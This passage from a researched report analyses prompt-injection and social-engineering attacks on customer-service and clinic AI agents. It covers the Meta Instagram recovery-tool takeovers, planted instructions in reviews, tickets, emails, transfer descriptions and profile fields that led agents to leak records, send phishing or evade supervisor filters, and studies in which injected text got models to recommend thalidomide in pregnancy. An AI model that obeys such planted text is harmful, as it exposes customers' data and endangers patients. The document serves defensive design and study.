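Suppose a caller gives a skin clinic's telephone agent the name and date of birth of a patient called Daniel. The caller is Daniel's former partner, who wants to know when he will be at the clinic. She needs no technical skill, and many people who know Daniel could supply the same facts.

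The agent first has to identify the patient. The caller supplies the name and date of birth and can, with some effort, fake the phone number that appears on the clinic's system. The agent can search the patient register, and if it mentions a patient's Tuesday appointment before verifying the caller, it has disclosed the visit. At a specialist clinic, a visit can reveal a diagnosis. Code should compare the caller's details with the record, send a one-time passcode to the phone number already on file, and limit the number of attempts. Until these checks succeed, the model should receive only the fact that the caller has not passed, so that it has no patient details to reveal.

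After a successful check, the software should also attach Daniel's patient number to the session. Later tools can then take the number from the session rather than from the model. Otherwise the caller could pass the check as herself and then ask the agent about another patient.

The agent next reads the calendar, which may contain every patient's name and reason for visiting. The caller can ask anything, including who has the appointment before hers or whether Daniel is coming in this week. If the tool puts a whole day's schedule into the context, the other patients' privacy depends entirely on the model not revealing it. A safer tool gives the model only the free times and the verified patient's own appointments.

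An agent that can choose a slot can change the schedule. The caller can ask for any date, claim that her case is urgent, or make repeated bookings. She might fill a week with appointments under invented names, leaving none for real patients, or cancel Daniel's appointment. Code should limit how many future appointments one patient or phone number can hold, and let the agent change only the verified patient's bookings. It should also check that the slot is still free and suits the type of visit. ReferralMD lets clinics set rules by visit reason, location, specialty and insurance, but such rules protect a calendar only if the software enforces them regardless of the model's output.

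Urgency is harder to check in code. A database can confirm that a slot is reserved for urgent cases, but not that a mole has changed since last week. The clinic could have the agent pass such claims to a nurse, which takes staff time, or accept them and lose a few urgent slots to people who exaggerate, the same choice a receptionist faces. Limits on the number of bookings can also turn away legitimate users, because a father arranging appointments for four children looks much like somebody trying to block the calendar.

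The agent then writes the reason for the visit into the medical record, and the caller controls every word of it. She could report an allergy that Daniel doesn't have, or include web code that runs when a receptionist opens the booking, as happened with Lenovo's chatbot. Another model might also read the note later. Code should limit the note's length, display it as plain text, and store it in a separate field marked as unverified information from the caller. If a short list of reasons is enough, the agent can choose from it instead of writing free text.

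Last, the agent sends a confirmation in the clinic's name. If it accepts the caller's claim that she has a new email address, it could send her Daniel's appointment details. If she could also influence the wording, she could use the clinic to send a convincing scam to somebody else. The software should take the address from the record and fill in a fixed template. Before changing the address, it should send a message to the old one and wait for approval.

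With these checks, the agent would give Daniel's former partner nothing, even if she deceived it. She could get further by intercepting his passcode or persuading a member of staff to skip the check. The checks would also make the agent less convenient for real patients, particularly those who have changed their phone number, who would have to wait for a person.

### The Instagram takeovers

An agent at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, sent private links to whatever address the requester supplied. In March 2026, Meta announced the worldwide release of an AI support assistant that could take actions for users, including resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). The assistant had also started helping people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. A few months earlier, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*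 (2025) had described a recovery process in which the company's systems were better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations, and users could take a selfie video as further proof of identity.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter dated 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains what went wrong with High Touch Support, the company's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram. People who were locked out could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. Because of a bug, the system did not check that this address belonged to the account, so it sent links even to addresses with no connection to the account. The recipient could then set a new password, and could also log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone.

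Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach, so it lasted just over six weeks. They list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and give 19 June as the date Meta notified users. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 people whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It called that figure an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the real owners. If the national total uses the same method, the true number of takeovers is probably somewhat lower than 20,225. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, instead reports "at least" 20,225.

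An intruder could have read the owner's direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and could have reached linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

The attacks became public on the last weekend of May, when instructions and a video spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the senior enlisted member of the U.S. Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the account of the cosmetics retailer Sephora was also taken over at about the same time.

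Some details remain uncertain. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that it used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, before the breach date in Maine's records. The attack probably didn't work on accounts with two-factor authentication. Engadget wrote that it did, but both Meta and the hackers quoted by Krebs on Security say the extra login step stopped it.

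Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it found the attack, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and made the affected accounts go through a security check. A spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the issue. The Next Web reports that the next day more users said they had lost their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. Some of these users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed then. Meta said it would repair the email check before bringing the tool back and was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

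### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most of the press reported that hackers had tricked the chatbot. In Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared the attack to criminals talking human support staff into giving them access. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life that draws on the Guardian.

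In its letter to Nebraska, Meta wrote that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". The developer Simon Willison (2026) also wrote that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, but he faulted Meta for connecting a support bot to a function that could hand over an account in one go.

The evidence mostly supports Meta and Willison on this point. The attackers claimed to own the account and gave a new email address, as a real owner who had lost access to an old mailbox would. They did not need to disguise their request or override any instructions. A web form with the same bug would also have sent the link to the wrong person.

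The system checked the wrong thing. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes a video in which the chatbot sends a verification code to the hacker's email address and the hacker returns it. This proves only that the hacker controls the mailbox, not that the mailbox has any connection to the account. The attackers also made their connections appear to come from near the owner's home, which seems to have satisfied another check. Location can help flag a suspicious login, but it is poor proof of identity because anyone can fake it.

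Three of the four premises in the general argument about how ordinary contact leads to harm held here. Anyone could write to the tool, it could reset passwords, and no working check stood between the request and the reset. By Meta's account, the system should have verified the address, but the bug disabled that check. The fourth premise, that the model confuses outsiders' text with instructions, didn't matter, because the tool was a confused deputy of the older kind, like Hardy's compiler.

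Moving a check from the system prompt into code is not enough, because the code can also be wrong. But this kind of check is easy to test. Meta could have requested a reset for a dummy account, supplied an unrelated address, and checked whether the system refused. The result should be the same every time, whereas a test of a model's judgement has to allow for many different wordings.

Meta's version should still be treated with caution, because the company has an interest in blaming a small bug rather than its new AI product, and the letter doesn't describe the model's instructions. If those instructions required the model to confirm ownership and the attackers used their messages to override them, this was prompt injection as well as a missing check.

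The press and Meta also describe slightly different actions. In Meta's letter, the system sends a reset link to an address not connected to the account. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker first asks the bot to link a new address to the account. If the bot could do that, comparing the address with those on the account would not have been enough, because the attacker's address would already have been among them. The system would also have to check changes to the contact details.

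Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, is more pessimistic. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and that LLM chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. He is right that nobody can list every story a thief might tell. But a check that sends links only to addresses the owner has already confirmed doesn't need such a list, because no story changes which addresses are on file. The model's trustworthiness matters much less if it can only request a link and code sets the destination.

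Schneier's objection is stronger for owners who no longer have access to any address or phone number on file. A strict check locks them out along with the thieves, so a person or a program has to judge other evidence, such as a selfie video, a familiar device or the owner's memory of when they opened the profile. An LLM that makes this judgement and can also reset the password is exposed to the persuasive stories Schneier has in mind. Human staff make mistakes too, and thieves have bribed phone company employees to help them steal Instagram names. But a person can take longer over a doubtful case, and victims of the takeovers told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person.

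## Complaints, reviews and forms that a model reads later

Most of the attackers described so far typed a message, saw the model's reply and could try again. But shops and clinics also store text from the public, such as reviews, complaint forms, delivery notes and support emails, and a model may read it weeks later while handling someone else's request. Planting hostile text there is a form of indirect injection.

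Because the model reads the text later, the victim is another customer or a member of staff, who asked an honest question and has no reason to doubt the answer. A single hostile review can affect everyone who asks about the product until somebody deletes it. Staff use the model that sorts complaints, so it can often open records or propose payments that the person complaining could not.

The attacker loses the chance to watch the model and adjust, though how much this matters depends on where the text goes. An attacker who plants a review can pose as a customer and ask the chatbot about the product until the trick works, but one who fills in a complaint form has to guess what software the shop uses and may never find out whether the attack succeeded.

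### One complaint about a kettle

Suppose Martin buys a kettle for £45 and it leaks. He fills in the shop's complaint form, describes the leak truthfully, and falsely claims that a manager has already agreed to pay him £200 for a damaged worktop.

**The web form.** Martin's words go into a field called "Description". At this point the shop knows exactly who wrote them.

The helpdesk software copies Martin's description into a ticket, next to the price and order date from the shop's own records. The database keeps these apart, but when a model fetches the ticket, all of it arrives under the message role "tool". The field name is then the only clue that a customer wrote part of the text.

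A careful automatic summary would read "Customer reports a leak and says a manager approved £200". A careless one would read "Leaking kettle, £200 approved by manager", which omits the last sign that the approval is only Martin's claim. The model can make this mistake without following a hidden instruction, because summarising means leaving words out. The helpdesk then saves the summary as its own text, so Martin's claim looks like information from the shop.

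The software sends the complaint summary and the refund policy to a model, which suggests a refund. The model never sees the complaint itself, so a filter for hostile text would find nothing at this stage. Even a model that followed its instruction hierarchy perfectly would probably suggest £200, because a manager's approval is a good reason to pay.

An employee called Aisha, who can approve payments, unlike Martin, sees the suggestion on her screen with a button beside it. She could open the original complaint, but the shop bought the summaries so that she wouldn't have to. Her approval is a real check only if the screen shows her the information she would need to doubt the suggestion. Checking the shop's record of approvals would have settled the matter before the ticket reached her.

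Martin's claim may also have an effect after his ticket is closed. If the shop lets the model search old tickets for similar cases, the model may treat his £200 as a precedent for the next person with a leaking kettle.

Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage customer records, had a very similar flaw. The Hacker News (2025) describes how the security firm Noma exploited it through a public form for sales enquiries. An attacker puts hostile text in the form's description field, which takes effect when an employee later asks Salesforce's AI agent to process the enquiry. The agent follows the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's, looks up sensitive customer data and sends it to an outside web address. Salesforce's software allowed this because the address was on a list of approved ones, but the address's registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for about $5.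 Salesforce has patched the flaw. Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that protects AI agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

### A patient's form

A summary of a clinic's intake form could also omit that a claim came from the patient. Suppose a new patient at a pain clinic writes on his form that his last specialist approved a higher dose of a strong painkiller, and a model summarizes the form for the doctor. If the summary leaves out "patient states", the claim appears beside his test results as though the clinic had confirmed it. The summary would look the same whether he lied to get the drug or misremembered.

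Prompt injection could also affect complaints that a model processes before staff see them. A patient disputing a bill might add text meant to make the model mark the complaint as urgent or put details from someone else's account in the draft reply. AI already drafts such replies at many American health systems, according to Asser's survey.

A false line in a medical record can do more damage than a wrong refund, because other clinics may receive copies and other models may summarise them. But doctors are used to patients misreporting their medicines. A doctor who checks the old prescription would catch this error, provided the summary shows there is something to check.

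### Reviews that chatbots already read

Kaya and colleagues set up their 17 chatbot plugins on a test site and found that 15 could copy third-party text along with the shop's own. Once the crawlers strip out a page's layout, a customer's review looks much like a product description. At least one plugin can also copy the page a visitor is viewing straight into the model's context. On a site that uses this feature, a hostile review could work as soon as it appeared.

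To find out whether real shops were exposed, the researchers randomly picked 100 that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 showed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about complaints in existing reviews, and 13 replied with specific details from the reviews.

Thirteen percent of the shops had already connected their chatbot to text that any customer could write. With a sample of 100, the true figure for shops using this plugin could be from about 8% to 21%. The researchers think they undercounted, because they asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several refused to discuss particular customers. They planted nothing on these sites, so the figure measures exposure, not successful attacks.

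They also checked which message role each plugin assigns to the text it retrieves. The right role for text that a stranger may have written is "tool", which carries the least authority. Only one of the 15 plugins used it. Three used "user", four used "assistant", and seven used "system", which gives a customer's review the same authority as the shop's instructions. The seven include the two most widely used plugins, and together they accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sites in the April 2025 count. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers couldn't see the role directly and inferred it by questioning the chatbot several times, so this breakdown is a little less certain than the crawling results.

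An owner would have trouble tracing such an attack, because only two of the 15 plugins show the retrieved text in their logs. With the others, the owner sees an ordinary question and a strange answer, with nothing to connect the answer to a review. The researchers told the makers of the two most widely used plugins about the risk, and neither had acted when the study came out.

### How often a planted review worked

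The researchers then planted a hostile review in their simulated water-bottle shop. An honest customer asked about a bottle, and the software retrieved the passage containing the review. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer the links. The researchers tested the same 11 models and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the success rates with the strict system prompt and no tags around the retrieved text.

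| How the model received the review | OpenAI (5 models) | Anthropic (3 models) | Google (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 24% | 30% | 53% |
| Separate "system" message | 24% | not possible | not possible |
| "Assistant" message | 14% | 0% | 13% |
| "User" message | 30% | 7% | 83% |
| "Tool" message | 6% | 0% | 13% |

The "tool" label was the safest for every maker, with 7 successful injections in 110 attempts. Wrapping the text in tags helped some models but did little for others. The strict system prompt helped moderately, probably because web search was part of the chatbot's job, as sending notifications had been in the earlier test.

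The averages combine very different results from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review in 9 of 10 attempts when it was at the end of the system prompt, and never when it had the "tool" label. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed it in any setting. The two models ranked the other way round in the notification test. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, including those that shouldn't be there.

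Some of the results are hard to explain. When the review had the "user" label, GPT-4o followed the instructions in it 9 times out of 10 with the shop's strict prompt, but never with the loose prompt. With ten runs per setting and one main attack text, any single result is weak evidence.

A low success rate is also more worrying here than for typed attacks, because one review can affect many customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the review in 3 of 10 attempts even with the safest label. At that rate, if 200 customers asked the chatbot about the bottle, about 60 might see a competitor's links. Newer models resist instructions in tool results much better, and some resisted every one in the fixed tests described earlier. Those results are less reassuring for a shop whose plugin labels reviews as "system", because nothing then marks the text as a tool result.

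### An inbox that anyone can write to

A few links to a rival's bottles are a nuisance. Security firms have demonstrated worse on systems connected to customer records.

The best-known demonstration is in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Microsoft had promoted a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. The agent read incoming emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right person. The researchers built a simplified replica and sent it emails with hostile instructions. The replica first disclosed the names of its data sources and tools. The researchers used those names to make it email them a whole file of account owners, and then dozens of complete customer records from Salesforce, without anyone having to click on anything or approve the messages.

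No real customer's data leaked. The file had about ten rows, and Mitchell notes that the researchers connected the replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment. They did not attack McKinsey's own agent, although they say its settings also let any email trigger it.

Zenity Labs reported the problem in February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid an $8,000 reward. The researchers' tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises hostile messages, and they expect other wordings to get past it. In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025), one of them also says that such agents often filter what comes in and what goes out, but have no filter between the model and its tools. The replica needed only one customer's details at a time, but nothing stopped it from fetching dozens and sending them to a stranger.

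Zenity sells protection for Copilot Studio agents, so it gains from alarming their owners. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but describes this one as sobering. Microsoft's reward is good evidence that the flaw was real. The attack is closer to direct injection than a planted review is, because the person who wrote the email also received the answer.

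Support tickets are closer to Martin's complaint. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support requests, by adding a hostile line to a ticket that requested data from another person's ticket. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent that was supposed to categorise the ticket carried out the request. It didn't need much access of its own, because it called on other agents that could read customer records and send email.

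ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. Costello told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, but the report from his firm, AppOmni, also recommends keeping agents' duties separate, which would have stopped the ticket-sorting agent from recruiting the others. AppOmni promotes its own monitoring product among the report's recommendations.

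The conditions for such attacks seem fairly common. SecurityWeek reports that the Zenity researchers found hundreds of Salesforce installations with automations that an attacker could target through a malicious support case. They also found hundreds of systems that automatically turn incoming emails into tickets.

### Filters that looked at the wrong text

In two demonstrations from April 2026, attacks got past defences that were already running. The first involved bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A bank transfer carries a short description, which the sender writes and the recipient's bank stores. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that their firm, Blue41, sent a €0.02 transfer with hostile text in the description. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it read the description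 and displayed a fake request to log in again. The request appeared inside the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than a scam email.

Bunq's filters missed the text because it resembled an ordinary payment description. The text became dangerous only when the assistant read it together with its other input. Bunq has since fixed the flaw, and Blue41 checked the fix. Blue41 published the case to advertise its work, and the attack was a controlled demonstration, so no customer lost money. Shops store similar short texts, such as gift messages and delivery instructions, usually without considering that an attacker could use them.

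In the other case, the hostile text never passed through the filter. Praetorian's *Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a client's customer service system in which a supervising model checked each chat message before the chatbot received it. The supervisor consistently blocked hostile messages. The testers then put hostile instructions in a field of their own customer profile, such as the name, and asked a harmless question in the chat. The supervisor approved the question, the software then added the profile to the context, and the chatbot followed the instructions.

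Praetorian sells security testing, doesn't name the client, and gives no success rate. The testers attacked only their own session, so they did not harm another customer. The design fault is still clear. The shop treated the profile as its own data because it came from the shop's database, but the customer had typed it. A model that helps staff, with much wider access than the public chatbot, might also read the same name field.

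### The unnamed retailer

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports the most serious claim, which is also the hardest to check. The research comes from Rein Security, a firm that argues for monitoring AI agents while they run. Its researchers examined the shopping assistant of a major retailer, which they don't name for legal reasons. The assistant's product comparison feature could fetch outside websites, which let them feed it their own text. The main chat window was meant to keep conversations to shopping, but the app's ordinary search box was less strict and gave them another way in.

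From there, the researchers say they obtained parts of the assistant's instructions and information about its tools, and finally ran their own code on the systems behind it. An attacker who could do that might reach whatever those systems can reach, which would be much worse than any wrong answer. The researchers say they changed no live systems and saw no data beyond their own session. They reported the flaws on 13 March 2026 and say the retailer had not fixed them when they published on 16 July.

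Microsoft and bunq acted on the findings about their products, and ServiceNow accepted Costello's description but disputed that it showed a flaw. Nobody outside Rein Security has confirmed this account. It is plausible because each stage resembles a known kind of mistake, but it deserves less weight than the others until the retailer or an independent tester supports it.

### Have criminals used it?

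Researchers carried out every attack described so far in this section, and most of them sell security products or services. If planting text in a complaint is this easy, a sceptic can fairly ask why these examples include no real victims.

Some of the flaws were found in real companies' chatbots. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for the flaws he found. One attack used the common option to email yourself a transcript of the chat. He forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer, then got it to send what was in effect a phishing email from the company's own address. De Ceukelaire works for Intigriti, which runs reward schemes of this kind. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer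 service agents* reports that his other targets included the document collections that agents read. The rewards suggest that the flaws were real, but he was a researcher, and the companies had invited people like him to look for them.

The best evidence of criminal interest in prompt injection comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026. The security company found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some of the products may not work, including one that hides its text in a part of a PDF that an AI agent might never read. Proofpoint also says that the vast majority of reports about prompt injection still come from research and speculation, because criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people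 pays so well.

Hostile text has appeared on live websites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents cases, and Proofpoint highlights a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system to approve its advertising. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both a report by the security firm Forcepoint and a Google study of two to three billion web pages a month, including forums and comment sections. The article reports that injections rose by 32% in three months, but that there was no sign of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

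Criminals have also targeted AI agents that can spend money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes websites, found by the security firm Zscaler, that contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models paid. The criminals' account had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no evidence that the trick worked on anyone. The targets were people's personal agents, not shop or clinic chatbots.

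None of these sources documents a criminal using a planted review, complaint, form or profile to attack a customer service system. In August 2026, a security executive interviewed for Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) was still predicting a wave of attacks on companies' AI agents.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Most of the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study keep no visible record of the text they retrieve, a successful attack may look like an ordinary wrong answer, and a shop that noticed one would have little reason to announce it. But if criminals were stealing customer records this way on a large scale, some of the records would probably have turned up for sale and allowed investigators to trace the theft. Such attacks are probably rare so far, likely because easier methods still work.

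The Instagram takeovers suggest how that could change. They show that criminals will attack a customer service agent once the method is simple and what they steal is easy to sell, though these attacks didn't involve planted text.

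## Health questions from patients

A chatbot that only answers health questions can still harm patients, though a clinic might regard it as its safest because it can't cancel an appointment or open a record. A patient may act on its answer by taking a drug, stopping one, or delaying care for chest pain. Some medical harm is permanent, so a clinic can't always make up for a wrong answer the way a shop can refund a customer it has misled.

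Bad chatbot advice can harm patients without an attacker. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital.

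HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) covers a study that rated 19.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions "highly problematic", though the questions included topics known to attract misinformation. Michael Foote, a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, told reporters that some of the suggested treatments hurt people directly, and others hurt them by replacing treatment that works.

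An attacker could push many patients towards the same wrong answer. Sellers of treatments have the clearest motive, and some already influence chatbots by legal means. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that six chatbots directed researchers who asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. This is marketing rather than prompt injection, but clinics that profit from it would also profit from injection.

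### The JAMA Network Open experiment

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) measured how often an attack could produce dangerous advice. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, and five clinicians sorted them by the harm the advice could do. In a milder scenario, the attacker tried to make the model recommend red ginseng for diabetes, which might delay proper care. In one of the most harmful, the goal was to have it recommend thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

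The researchers tested three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The model made its recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice.

In the attacked dialogues, software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. In the less dangerous scenarios, the instructions used the patient's details to make the product look like a sensible choice. For the most dangerous drugs, they cited invented studies or guidelines. Each scenario ran three times on each model with the attack and three times without it, giving 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

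| Model | Unsafe advice at the fourth turn | Unsafe advice at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked dialogues | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control dialogues (3.7%) contained an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, so the models mostly gave acceptable advice when nobody interfered. The sixth-turn result is more worrying, because the bad advice persisted in more than two-thirds of the attacked dialogues even after the patient had sensibly asked whether the treatment was safe. The attack did not cause all of this, since 10 of the 36 control dialogues about opioids also contained mildly inappropriate advice at that turn.

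The breakdown by harm level contains a mistake. The paper lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely high-harm ones, which would make 36 and 45 dialogues, but the results give 45 and 36. The success rates for the two levels are close, at 93.3% and 91.7%, so the mistake makes little difference. The control figures also disagree, with four unsafe replies overall but only one in the breakdown by scenario type. The overall success rate of 94.4% is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the scenarios.

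In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models with a refined attack, which added the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. There were too few runs to rank the models, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, but even that would be unacceptably high for thalidomide. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend the drug in all three of its attacked dialogues, but it faced the earlier version of the attack, so the results don't show that Anthropic's newer model was weaker.

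### Who could change a patient's question

In this experiment, software inserted the hostile instructions between the patient and the model, and the patients themselves typed nothing hostile. In the follow-up test, the software imitated malicious code running in the patient's browser. Lee and colleagues suggest that a compromised browser extension or third-party plugin could insert instructions this way. The company that supplies the chat window, or anyone who broke into its systems, could also do it.

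All of these attackers would already have a lot of power. A browser extension that can rewrite a patient's question can usually also rewrite the answer on her screen, and no model could prevent that. An attacker might still prefer to change the question, because the model would then write a fluent reply that fitted the patient's case and justify it when she asked about safety. The experiment assumed that the attacker already had access and measured how readily a model would produce such replies.

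The study also assumed that the hostile text arrived inside the patient's own message. The researchers argue that poisoned documents could have a similar effect, but they did not test any. A document should carry less authority than a patient's message if the software labels it correctly, so the 94.4% rate doesn't apply to a tampered leaflet in a clinic's document store.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a related attack on a medical application. The testers logged in as an ordinary user and altered data that the browser sent to the server with each request. A redesigned version of the application stopped this attack by keeping that data out of the model's instructions. A chatbot still has to read the patient's question, so the redesign would not stop someone who altered the question itself.

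The experiment used simulated patients and commercial models on their own, not a working clinic service. A clinic might forbid its chatbot to recommend any drugs, or use other software to check each answer for drug recommendations. The results suggest that a clinic can't rely on models like these to refuse once hostile text is in the patient's message, but they don't suggest that 94% of attacks on clinic chatbots would work, or show how likely a patient is to encounter an attack.

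Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 resembled real clinical use. They classed an earlier version of this experiment as unrealistic because it relied on intentional deception. That criterion is sensible for studies of everyday reliability, but a security test has to include deception.

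Attacks on a healthcare portal rarely succeeded in Zhang's benchmark, while the success rate in the JAMA Network Open study was 94.4%. Both studies tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. But Zhang's attackers wanted something for themselves, usually medical records. In the JAMA Network Open study, patients asked innocent questions and expected a recommendation, so the attacker only had to change which treatment the model recommended. A model can protect records well and still be easily manipulated into recommending a different drug.

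### False claims and newer models

Several tests from 2026 used false medical claims instead of hidden commands, though the difference matters little to a patient who acts on the answer. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added one plausible false sentence supporting a wrong option. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4, set to medium reasoning, abandoned 36.1% of its originally correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to high reasoning, had the best score on the original questions but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers.

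The models did much better when they also saw a true sentence supporting the right option, abandoning 18.7% of their correct answers on average. The stronger commercial models abandoned fewer than 10%. A clinic that supplies reliable guidance along with each question might get some of the same protection. A few of the questions were flawed, since reviewers agreed that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of the items they checked. The models are also a generation old. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which also tested GPT-5.4, found the same general effect. It also found that simply naming a wrong answer did more damage than giving false evidence for it.

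False claims that looked like guidelines, discharge notes or official procedures succeeded most often in Zhou and colleagues' test, at a rate of 69.5%. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports a similar pattern in a study of 20 models published in The Lancet Digital Health. The models accepted about 9% of false claims written in casual language and 46% of those written like a hospital note. They were less likely to accept a claim when it rested on a senior doctor's endorsement. They seem to have learned that people on the internet invoke experts to win arguments, but not that anyone can imitate a discharge note. This probably helps explain why invented guidelines worked so well in the JAMA Network Open study.

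Small models may be less sceptical of claims attributed to doctors. In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) tested a small medical model that anyone can download and build into an app. The model almost never agreed that a patient could skip emergency care when asked plainly, but it agreed about 25% of the time when the patient claimed that a doctor had already said so. Blunt orders to ignore its rules had no clear effect. The overall failure rate of 38.0% is harder to interpret because it includes some sound answers. The model correctly warned against taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, for example, but this counted as a failure because its maker doesn't want it to judge drug combinations at all.

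An attack can also succeed without doing much harm. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) rated the answers of 13 older open models by how badly they could hurt a patient. When the hostile text was in a retrieved document instead of the question, a larger share of the failures were moderate rather than severe. This pattern is more useful than the exact rates, because the researchers used an LLM to judge the answers and counted an answer as unsafe whenever the LLM's verdict was unreadable, which happened more than a quarter of the time.

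A model that can take actions can do more harm. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests in which users asked medical agents with tools to do harmful things, such as ignoring an allergy. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 12.9% of cases when users asked plainly and in 54.7% when they used adversarial messages. These agents do a clinician's work rather than answer patients, so the results are weak evidence of how a symptom chatbot would behave.

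### A live chatbot and a thousand conversations

Few researchers have published tests of services that real patients use. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a public chatbot that used a small collection of educational material to answer patients' questions. They don't name the chatbot or the disease it covers. They used another LLM to try eight ways of getting it to reveal its system prompt, and it generally deflected these attempts.

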